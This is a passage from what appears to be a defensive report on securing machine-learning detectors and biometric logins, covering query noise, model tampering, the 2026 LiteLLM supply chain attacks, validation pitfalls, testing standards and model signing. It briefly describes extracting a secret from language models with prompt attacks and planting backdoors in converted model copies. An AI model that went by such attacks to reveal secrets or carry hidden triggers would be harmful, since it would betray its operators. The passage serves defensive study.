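and δᵢ measures how far the feature has moved from normal. The constant α sets how strongly the defence reacts. A packet of 600 bytes might appear to the detector as 603, for example. The attacker can no longer tell exactly which change to the traffic caused a change in the detector's behaviour.

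Ennaji and colleagues tested the defence on a random forest using 1,314,720 flows from a public dataset. They report that it confuses attackers while preserving the detector's performance. The detection rates do not support this, although the accuracy figures seem to.

| Attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Attacks detected without noise | Attacks detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
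| Quiet probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search for the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

In the probing test, the improvement in accuracy is misleading because 89.1% of the flows were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had the same accuracy. The noise seems to have made the detector classify nearly all flows, including the attacks, as harmless. In the transfer test, the detector flagged 83% of the harmless flows before the noise was added, so the noise removed many false alarms but also more than half of the detections. The boundary test used only 100 flows.

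In another test, the defence added noise to just 100 of the 1,314,720 flows, and the detector kept its usual 97% detection rate. This suggests the defence doesn't harm detection, but so little noise would hardly have changed the rate whether or not it confused attackers. A better test would compare how accurately an attacker could copy the detector with and without the noise.

An attacker may also be able to average the noise away. Random noise between −3 and 3 bytes has a standard deviation of about 1.7, which falls to 0.17 when averaged over 100 repetitions of the same probe. The repetitions take longer and give the defender more chances to notice, so noise may work best as a way to slow copying, like a limit on the number of queries.

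### Changing the model or the software around it

An attacker who gains control of the system that runs a model doesn't need to deceive the model.

| Target | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Model file | Change the parameters, or hide a program in a file format that runs code when opened |
| Update channel | Send a changed model or program to every customer |
| Serving software, which passes inputs to the model and returns its answers | Read the inputs, replace the answers or steal stored keys |
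| Administrators' credentials | Change the threshold, switch off alarms or delete logs |

An attacker may need to change only one number in the model. The two-feature detector described earlier calculates 0.5a + 0.5b and raises an alarm at 0.6, so it flags a file theft with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, which scores 0.80. If an attacker changes the second weight to 0.1, the same theft scores 0.52 and raises no alarm. The program still runs normally, and a code review would find nothing wrong because the code hasn't changed. The company could detect the change by comparing the model file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the original. It could also test the detector on known attacks, though a careful attacker would choose a change that affects few of them.

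### The LiteLLM attacks

In 2026 attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that developers use to send requests to different companies' AI models. A gateway of this kind often holds the keys to those models, and it may run alongside a company's cloud and database credentials. The first attack went through a security tool, as Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes:

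1. On 19 March TeamPCP, a criminal group, used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a popular program that checks software for vulnerabilities.
2. The automated system that builds LiteLLM installed Trivy and ran it, which let the malicious version read the system's secrets.
3. The group stole the tokens that allowed LiteLLM's developers to publish on PyPI, the public store for Python packages.
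4. On 24 March it used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

The malicious versions searched computers for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's March *Security Update* (2026) says they were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 downloads even if everyone had received a malicious version.

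PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, specified exact versions, so its users were safe.

In August the security company Hudson Rock reported that it had obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed but stressed that exposure doesn't prove a break-in. CloudSEK also told ITPro that attackers with these credentials could simply log in, and that security teams find such activity much harder to detect (*The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, 2026). A login model can still flag an unfamiliar device when a person logs in, but programs often use keys to reach each other without such a check.

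The attack also came close to the tools that sort security alerts. Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for investigating alerts, reported in *LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) that its tools include LiteLLM, but that it had used only unaffected versions and its customers were unharmed.

On 21 October an attacker published another malicious version. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces this attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May. The company removed the file containing the key but didn't cancel the key, which still worked five months later. The attacker used it to get into an internal tool for running AI agents and found a token there that gave control of LiteLLM's code repositories.

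According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used the accounts of three engineers. The attacker used one to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records that would have helped investigators. Requiring a second person's approval did not help because the attacker controlled both accounts. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built and signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The attack also reached the public Docker images, which had been safe in March.

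Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to.

### Ordinary software attacks and what to fix first

Kate told Powell that most recent incidents described as AI supply chain attacks had been "very traditional software supply chain compromises". She said that attackers were exploiting enthusiasm for AI and poor security practices, and that developers could have prevented many of the incidents by designing for known risks.

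The LiteLLM attacks fit her description. The attackers stole publishing tokens and took over accounts, and no report of the attacks describes tampering with a model. Mistral, a French AI company, suffered a similar attack in May 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of its Python package. LiteLLM's May *Security Update* (2026) notes that the same campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, a store for JavaScript software.

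But her claim covers only the incidents people have discovered. Stolen credentials eventually turn up in an archive or an access log, and malware scanners can recognise a malicious program. A changed weight in a detector leaves fewer traces. Kate also mentioned that defenders had quickly stopped some recent supply chain attacks because the attackers lacked expertise, which suggests that a large share of the known cases were clumsy. So the known incidents are good evidence that ordinary attacks are common but weaker evidence that attacks on models are rare.

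Ordinary security should usually still come first, since hardening a model doesn't stop an attacker who can switch it off. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year that someone takes over the software around its model, and a 2% chance that someone deceives the model. Halving the first risk removes 5 percentage points, while eliminating the second removes only 2. The risk of deception could be much higher for a face login open to the whole internet, because any visitor can send it inputs without breaking into anything.

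Some of the ordinary measures take little effort. If a company cancels a leaked key on the day it discovers the leak, attackers can't use the key five months later. PyPI recommends that companies specify exact versions of the packages they use and wait, for example three days, before installing new versions. PyPI removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM within three hours in March and two hours in October, so a three-day delay would have kept out both. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to scan for vulnerabilities and install those fixes early.

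A company may not know that it uses a package, because other software can install it automatically. Before it can apply these measures, the company needs a list of everything its security tools depend on, and it has to ask vendors about the dependencies it can't see.

### When one product fails everywhere

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM reached thousands of organisations through one package. An accident two years earlier showed that a failure can spread even further when the shared product is a security tool with deep access to its customers' computers.

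On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software for Windows. The update was a file of instructions for recognising suspicious behaviour, not a new program or a learned model. The instructions called for 21 values, but the software supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

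CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Withdrawing the file couldn't repair machines that had already crashed, so staff had to fix many by hand.

Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting did not apply to files of this kind, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. If it had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and watched for crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

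The accident shows what an attacker could reach by taking over an update channel like this one, though not that an attacker could have sent such a file. A large security vendor probably protects its update channel better than a small open-source project does. An attacker who did take over the channel would probably avoid crashes, which everyone notices, and instead make every customer's detector ignore one particular program.

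Sharing a product makes companies fail together, even if it doesn't necessarily increase the average number of failures. If 20 companies each use a different product with a 5% chance of failing in a year, they can expect one failure a year between them. If they all use the same product, the expected number is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 fail on the same day and compete for the same repair staff. A large vendor may still be the safer choice for a single company if its product fails less often. But when a country's airlines, banks and hospitals all choose that vendor, the combined risk is greater than any of them has reason to consider.

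An organisation can decide in advance what its login system does when the model stops responding. If the system accepts a password alone, an attacker with a stolen password can get in by overloading the model. If it refuses everyone, overloading the model locks out the whole workforce. Asking for a code from the user's phone instead avoids both problems, provided the codes don't depend on whatever has failed.

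## Testing models and data before relying on them

A company can find many weaknesses in a login model or detector before an attacker does if it tests the model before relying on it. This work, called validation, has four steps:

1. Check where the data and the model came from, and what the data contain.
2. Measure accuracy on data that are newer than the training data, and on data from somewhere else.
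3. Have people who know how the model and its defences work try to defeat them.
4. Repeat the tests before each update goes live.

The order matters because a good accuracy figure means little if the data behind it are unsuitable.

### Examining the data

Provenance records show where a company's data came from, but somebody still has to check whether the data represent the problem. A dataset can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained Drebin, an existing detector of malicious Android apps, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It detected 96% of the malicious apps, but only 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. The web address play.google.com was one of the features it associated most strongly with harmless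 apps, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

Accuracy barely revealed the problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

Comparing the model with a simple rule can also expose poor data. Arp and colleagues did this with Kitsune, a detector that takes 115 measurements of each packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks. Its developers had published 119 minutes of traffic from a small network on which malware began to spread. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88% of the malicious packets. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusual counts caught 99.6%.

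Arp and colleagues don't claim that the rule would catch this malware on a real network, where an infection would be much harder to spot. But if a simple rule does as well as the model, either the test is too easy or the company doesn't need the model.

### How ordinary tests mislead

Developers commonly test a classifier by shuffling their labelled records, training on about 80% of them and measuring accuracy on the rest. Suppose the records include a flood of 10,000 nearly identical connections. Shuffling puts about 8,000 of them in the training data and 2,000 in the test data, so the test mostly measures whether the model recognises a flood it was trained on.

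Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers, published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences, for ten mistakes of this kind. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a shorter version of their study, gives the share of papers in which each mistake was fully present. Six of the ten mistakes matter most here.

| Mistake | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data don't represent the real problem | 60% |
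| Data snooping: training uses information that nobody would have in practice | 57% |
| Testing only in a laboratory | 47% |
| Unsuitable measures of performance | 33% |
| Inadequate account of possible attackers | 17% |
| Base rate fallacy: ignoring how rare attacks are | 10% |

Including partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping affected 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes. Arp and colleagues define data snooping to include both leaked test data and random splits that mix past and future records, and they don't count the splits separately.

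The base rate fallacy was less common but can have serious consequences. If half the test records are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will seem excellent, because 99% of its alerts are real. At the company with 100 malicious events among 1,000,000 a day, only about 1% of the detector's alerts would be real.

The reviewers chose 30 prominent papers, so the percentages may not apply to security research in general, let alone to commercial products. But the reviewers gave the papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the mistakes.

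Later reviews of newer methods found similar problems. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 66 security papers that used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. Fifteen were about intrusion detection. All 66 papers had at least two of eleven mistakes, with an average of 5.8 each. One mistake is a reward that doesn't match the task, which could lead a network defence to lock every account.

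*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine mistakes in each. In 65% of the papers, the model had seen, or probably had seen, data it shouldn't have. Language models train on so much public text that it may include the test data. In an experiment, moving 20% of the test data into training raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real. The three reviews used different lists of mistakes, so their counts can't show whether research has improved.

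### Newer data and data from elsewhere

The size of the error from random shuffling varies a lot. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared shuffling with a split that kept each traffic recording entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. With one set of features, the detection rate was 94% after shuffling but 80% with whole recordings. F1 was 88% in both cases because shuffling also produced more false alarms, so a company that looked only at F1 would have missed the difference. When the features included timestamps, F1 exceeded 99% with either split because the date and time of day identified the attacks.

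In another experiment, researchers trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that a random forest still detected 99.5% of known attacks. The researchers had set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1%, but the rate was 1.6% on the later traffic. If the earlier company's rate of 0.1% rose in the same proportion, its analysts would get about 1,600 false alerts a day instead of 1,000.

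Moving a model to a different network usually lowers its performance much more than testing it on later data. In *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026), a study of malware on connected devices, splitting the data by time reduced F1 by less than 0.01, while testing on a dataset left out of training reduced it from about 0.83 to 0.56 on average. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was the best model when training and test data came from the same dataset, but its accuracy was 38% when trained on one dataset and tested on another, and 40% in the opposite direction. Part of the drop came from the setup, since the two datasets had only seven features in common.

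These drops matter most to a company that buys a detector trained on other networks. A company that trains on its own traffic avoids much of the problem, but its network will change too. Randomly shuffling traffic between the training and test sets hides that change, and a time-ordered split may contain little of it if the dataset covers only a few days. The most useful test data is therefore the company's own recent traffic, with some real or staged attacks.

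Information from the test period can still leak into a detector when the data is split by time. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, mentions measurement windows that span the split and rescaling that uses the whole dataset. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes detectors whose thresholds depend on scores from the entire test period, which would not be available when the first alert came in.

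To avoid this, developers can divide the data into three periods, training on the oldest, setting the threshold on the next and saving the newest for the final test. If the model fails and they change it, they need data from another new period to test it again, because they now know what was in the last one.

### Attacking the model with full knowledge

Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who studies the particular system and adapts to it. They prefer white-box tests where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

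elShehaby and Matrawy would object that few real attackers have such knowledge. A successful white-box attack is indeed weak evidence that criminals will succeed, but a model that withstands one has passed a harder test than most criminals could set. A company with a small budget could start with changes that require no knowledge of the model, such as padding packets, since real attackers are most likely to use those.

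If a company puts a filter in front of its detector, the testers should try to get past both at once. If they replayed traffic altered to fool only the detector, the filter would look more effective than it is.

Testing against altered attacks can't replace testing against new ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, researchers also removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and measured how often the model detected it. These are the results with the time-ordered split:

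| Model | Known attacks, altered to evade detection | Attack types missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 98.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 80.3% | 18.2% |

XGBoost withstood altered traffic almost as well as the forest but detected only about half as many of the unfamiliar attacks. The forest did well in the first column but very poorly in the experiments by Raj, Bastian and colleagues, so a robustness figure depends heavily on how the testers alter the traffic.

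### What biometric laboratories test

Most companies cannot make silicone masks or build their own face-swapping tools, so they rely on laboratories to test their defences. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to a real camera. For injection attacks, which replace the camera's data, laboratories can use CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification that the European standards body CEN published in November 2024.

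CEN wrote *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) because the ISO series identifies nine points where someone can attack a biometric system but deals only with attacks in front of the sensor. CEN's document covers attacks that replace a recording before the software extracts features from it. It defines each type of attack by how the fake gets into the system and what kind of fake it is, such as deepfake videos made with one program. Six ways in and five kinds of fake would make 30 types. Testers rate an attack by the time, skill, equipment and knowledge it requires.

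A system can pass a presentation test and fail an injection test, or the reverse. A presentation test always uses a real camera, so a system that never checks the source of its video can get a perfect score. An injection test uses no physical masks, so a system could pass it by detecting false cameras and still accept a mask. The defences overlap, since software that recognises a mask's texture might also recognise an injected video of a mask, but neither test measures both.

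The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, certifies products that accredited laboratories have tested. According to the revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), it added deepfake videos to its presentation tests in 2023. A buyer told that a product was tested against deepfakes should therefore ask whether the laboratory played them to a camera or injected them into the system, bypassing the camera. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, notes that FIDO's face verification requirements address injection but don't require independent laboratories to carry out injection attacks. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but his advice is sensible whichever product a company buys. The buyer should ask which laboratory tested for injection, when, with which tools, and whether the tests covered phones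 and web browsers.

The face verification certificate also doesn't cover forged documents, which FIDO tests in a separate programme, so it wouldn't have covered those used in the Dutch bank fraud.

In October 2026 Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* reported that version 5.0 of the requirements would bring face verification closer to NIST's digital identity guidelines. Level 2 tests will involve more people and set lower limits for wrongly accepting strangers and wrongly rejecting genuine users. Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability* gave those limits as 1% and 7% in October 2024, when laboratories' fakes had to succeed less than 4% of the time. In August 2026 FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active, so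 buyers should check which version a certificate refers to. Neither reported change would fill the gap that Haider describes.

Biometric Update's report also shows that a test can easily be too weak. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, said that most of the benchmark deepfakes her laboratory examined didn't match the person they were supposed to imitate. A face matcher would probably reject those fakes anyway, so catching them is little evidence that a detector works. Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium said that emulators, programs that imitate a phone, mostly fail to beat injection detection. A vendor could therefore report blocking many emulator attacks without having faced a serious attempt.

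ISO is developing its own standard for detecting biometric injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, based on the European one. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the ISO standard will probably score attacks by complexity.

### What a clean result proves

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a face verification product from iProov with an attack success rate of 0.00%. Attacks could still succeed, and how much the figure shows depends on how many attempts the laboratory made.

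If each attack has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). After 300 failed attempts and no successes, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n failed attempts with no successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

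| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Testing whether a face recognition system confuses strangers takes much less work than testing it with fakes such as masks. An early draft of the FIDO requirements called for at least 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs (245 × 244 / 2). If none of those pairs matched, and the pairs were independent, the false match rate would be below about 0.01%. The pairs aren't quite independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. To get the same limit for masks, testers would have to present them about 30,000 times.

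Real tests use far fewer presentations. In 2022 the testing laboratory iBeta offered a Level 2 presentation test of a complete face login system with six people, five kinds of fake and 300 presentations. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) allows up to 1% of presentations, or three, to succeed. If the presentations were divided equally, each kind of fake would get 60. If none of those 60 succeeded, that kind's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%. If all three permitted successes came from the same kind, its measured rate would be 5%, and its true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

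The attempts may not be independent either. Six people and five kinds of fake give 30 combinations, so each would be tried ten times. If the system always rejects a particular mask for the same reason, ten attempts with it provide little more information than one. If no fake is accepted, counting only the 30 combinations raises the upper limit on the acceptance rate to about 10%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of attack tried, and more tests of the same kinds would not extend it to others. iBeta's testers could spend up to $300 on materials for each kind of fake, so their result doesn't show how often a $3,000 mask or an injected video would succeed.

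A percentage may be the wrong measure for injection attacks. An expert quoted in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) contrasts the statistics of biometric testing with the question that information security testers ask, "did I get in or not?" If 299 injection methods fail and one works every time, the measured attack success rate is 0.3%, but an attacker who knows the working method will always get in.

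### A release gate for each new version

A test result applies only to the model version tested. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of how malware classifiers age, found that even regular retraining may not keep their performance consistent. A company therefore needs a release gate, a fixed set of checks that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one.

The central part of the gate is a collection of known attacks. Suppose it contains 2,000, of which the old version of a detector catches 1,800 and the new one 1,820. The new version may have caught 80 attacks that the old one missed and missed 60 that the old one caught. If 45 of those 60 are backdoor traffic, the update has made it easier for an intruder to keep access to a machine, even though the total improved. The gate should therefore compare the versions separately for each type of attack and stop the release if detection of any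 type gets noticeably worse.

The overall gain could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to catch any of the 140 attacks on which they disagree, and the new version would still catch 80 or more of them about one time in twenty.

The company has to keep its collection of test attacks away from both attackers and developers. An attacker who can edit it could remove the attack they plan to use, and one who can read it could choose an attack it doesn't contain. If developers train on the attacks their model missed, its next score will rise even if it still misses similar ones. They can instead train on fresh examples of the same type. The company should add new attacks regularly but keep the old ones, so that it can compare model versions over time.

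The company also has to test a new version on recent harmless activity, because a collection of attacks can't show how many false alarms it will raise. One way is to run the new version alongside the old one for a week. Both score the same live traffic, but only the old version raises alarms. If they disagree on 0.05% of 1,000,000 events a day, analysts can check a sample of the 500 daily disagreements.

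Rollback means going back to the previous version of a model when a new one fails in use. The company has to store the old model together with its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. Rolling back also restores the old version's weaknesses. If an intruder has been poisoning the data for weeks, yesterday's version will be almost as bad as today's, so the company needs older versions too.

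Language models supplied over the internet are harder to control because vendors may change them without changing the name. Evertz and colleagues gave several versions of OpenAI's models a secret and tried 16 kinds of attack to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.6% of attempts, and a later one in 16.1%. Those models are now old, but a company that uses a newer one to sort alerts faces the same uncertainty. The company can request a fixed version and test any replacement before switching. If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the company can't return to it and needs another control.

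An anomaly detector that updates its baseline every day needs an automatic gate, since nobody has time to review each change. In the earlier example of a moving centre, the detector at first flagged everything beyond 1, and an attacker needed 2,000 points to make it accept an attack at 3. Suppose the company tests each updated baseline with a known attack at 2 and blocks the update if the detector accepts it. The gate would stop the attacker after about 1,000 points. But if the attacker shifted the baseline in a direction where the company had no test attack, the gate would not block the update.

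## Restricting access to the model and the power of its decisions

Some attacks will get past any test a company runs beforehand. The company can reduce the damage by limiting who can reach the model and what the model can decide alone.

### Separate rights over the model

People and programs query a model, label its data, retrain it, change its threshold and deploy new versions. An intruder who takes over an account that can do all of these can attack the model in any of those ways. Least privilege gives each account only the rights its work requires. The NCSC recommends least privilege for the systems where developers train models, with two-person controls where necessary.

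| Right | Attack that a restriction blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Copying it, or tuning an input by trial and error | Queries through a public login page |
| Label data | Marking attacks as harmless | Provoked alerts that honest analysts label correctly |
| Retrain | Training on data the intruder chose | Poisoned traffic in the ordinary data |
| Change the threshold | Silencing all alarms with one setting | Evasion at the normal threshold |
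| Deploy a version | Replacing the model | A takeover of everyone who must approve the release |

Labelling is hard to restrict because many people do it. The NCSC suggests dividing a dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes cryptographically signing each record together with its label, so that a later change to either can be detected. An attacker would then have to insert a bad record before anyone labels it, or become a labeller. If three people label each record and the majority decides, one dishonest labeller can change a label only when another mistakenly chooses the same wrong label.

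Separate accounts don't help if an intruder captures several at once, as the attacker behind October's malicious LiteLLM release did. Separation also slows urgent work, and a company with two engineers may not have enough people to maintain it.

### Fewer and vaguer answers

Limits on queries make a model slower to copy. In the earlier example, copying an email filter took 10,001 emails when the filter returned exact scores and about 100,000 when it didn't. If the company accepted 200 test emails a day from each account, an attacker with one account would need about 50 days with exact scores and about 500 days without them.

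| What the filter reveals | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 50 days | 1 day |
| Delivered or not | 500 days | 10 days |

If the company also retrains the filter every 90 days, the attacker with one account and no scores never finishes copying the current version, but the attacker with 50 accounts has an up-to-date copy for 80 of every 90 days. The limit therefore has to apply to something hard to obtain in large numbers. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key to query a model.

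Coarse scores also slow the attacker. If the filter rounds its scores to the nearest ten, a word that raises an email from 62 to 64 has no visible effect, and the attacker must first find an email close to a rounding boundary. The NCSC recommends giving ordinary users less detail than engineers and administrators, who need the detail to diagnose faults. It warns that some attacks, though harder, need only the model's output.

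Neither limit affects an attacker who has bought the product and can query it at home, and both do little against someone whose first attempt is good. NIST's guidelines for logging in to US government services allow five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if the system has an adequate liveness check. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt, and the system switches off biometric login after 50 failures, or 100 with the liveness check. With a false match rate of one in 10,000, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of 100 random strangers would get in. The voice clone in the earlier example, which passed 20% of the time, would have a 67% chance of getting in within five independent attempts.

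### What a signed model file proves

A developer can sign a model by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and signing the list of fingerprints with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files haven't changed since. In April, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this, which Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop.

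The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three claims that a signature can support. An integrity claim covers which files the signer released, a provenance claim covers how the signer made them, and a property claim covers a quality of the model, such as its test score. In each case the buyer learns from the signature who made the claim but still has to decide whether to believe it. A signature alone doesn't show that a model is accurate or robust. If someone planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data before the developer signed the model, the signature will still be valid.

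The coalition recommends checking the model's signature after downloading it and again just before loading it. Many companies may skip these checks. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

The signature also has to cover everything that affects the decision. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign some files, such as the parameters, but not the templates and settings around them, which an attacker can then change. For an intrusion detector, the signed bundle should include the threshold and the software that calculates the features. Otherwise an attacker can raise the threshold until no alarm sounds, without changing the signed parameters.

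Converting a signed model creates another gap. People who run language models on their own computers often use a compressed copy with less precise parameters, usually made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the original signature doesn't cover this copy, and that a dishonest converter can validly sign a copy with a backdoor. The best check would be to repeat the conversion and compare the files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded sources of such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none recorded enough detail to do this. The check can work, since they reproduced seven of eight files exactly after working out the missing settings. A company that uses a compressed model to sort alerts could avoid the problem by converting the signed original itself.

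### Layers that fail to the same trick

A company can use two checks so that an attacker has to pass both. Suppose 10% of attackers can pass the first check on its own and 5% can pass the second on its own. If the checks are independent, 0.5% pass both (10% × 5%). If every attacker who can pass the second check can also pass the first, 5% pass both, and the first check adds no protection.

Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. If the checks have pass rates a and b, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the share of attackers who pass both is

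ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

| Correlation | Attackers who pass both | Share of those past the first check who also pass the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between two detectors' errors more than doubles the number of attackers who get past both. Two vendors' products can make correlated errors because they learned from the same data. If a public malware collection contains hardly any examples of one technique, every detector trained on it may miss that technique.

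In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They trained several kinds of model on the same house-price data and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated, strongly so among three of the models, including a random forest and XGBoost. On photographs, two convolutional networks made similar errors, but these were only weakly correlated with the errors of other kinds of model. Errors were more widely correlated among language models adapted to the same financial text, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar designs.

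These were ordinary errors by models trained on small datasets, and the researchers had not tried to maximise accuracy. An attack built on one model can also fool another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that altered inputs made with an adversarially trained model fooled other models more often than inputs made with an ordinary one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks transferred well between models hardened in this way, even if their designs differed, and poorly between other pairs of models. Two vendors' detectors could therefore fail together more often if both were hardened by the same method.

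*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) took inputs designed to fool each of eight models and tested them on the other seven. None of the eight was immune. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted every mistake on an altered input as transfer, and a model may make a few mistakes on unaltered inputs too. Training models on the same data also does not make them fail identically. In Alatawi's experiments, LightGBM caught far more of the altered traffic than a random forest trained on the same flows.

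A buyer can ask vendors which data they trained their models on, but choosing checks that rely on different evidence is safer. Disguising network traffic doesn't automatically hide the program that sends it, so a detector that watches programs on each computer is a better second layer than another traffic model.

### When the design matters more than the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should spend their effort on the system around a model before they try to make the model itself robust. They compare the cost of errors with and without hardening. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its decisions that involve an attack, and z the accuracy that hardening costs. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and their formula lets the hardened model err on attacks only as often as on anything else. If an ordinary error costs c and a successful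 attack costs k times as much, the two models break even when

(1 − p)z = kp(A − z)

If both errors do equal harm, this becomes z = pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its decisions, the hardened version is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. This threshold depends heavily on how much harm an attack does.

| Share of decisions that are attacks | Accuracy worth giving up, equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
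|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |

The table leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues estimate that a hardened model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train. A company also has to estimate p, which Raff and colleagues suggest doing by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. If 3,000 checks find no attack, p is probably below 0.1%, provided the people checking can recognise an attack.

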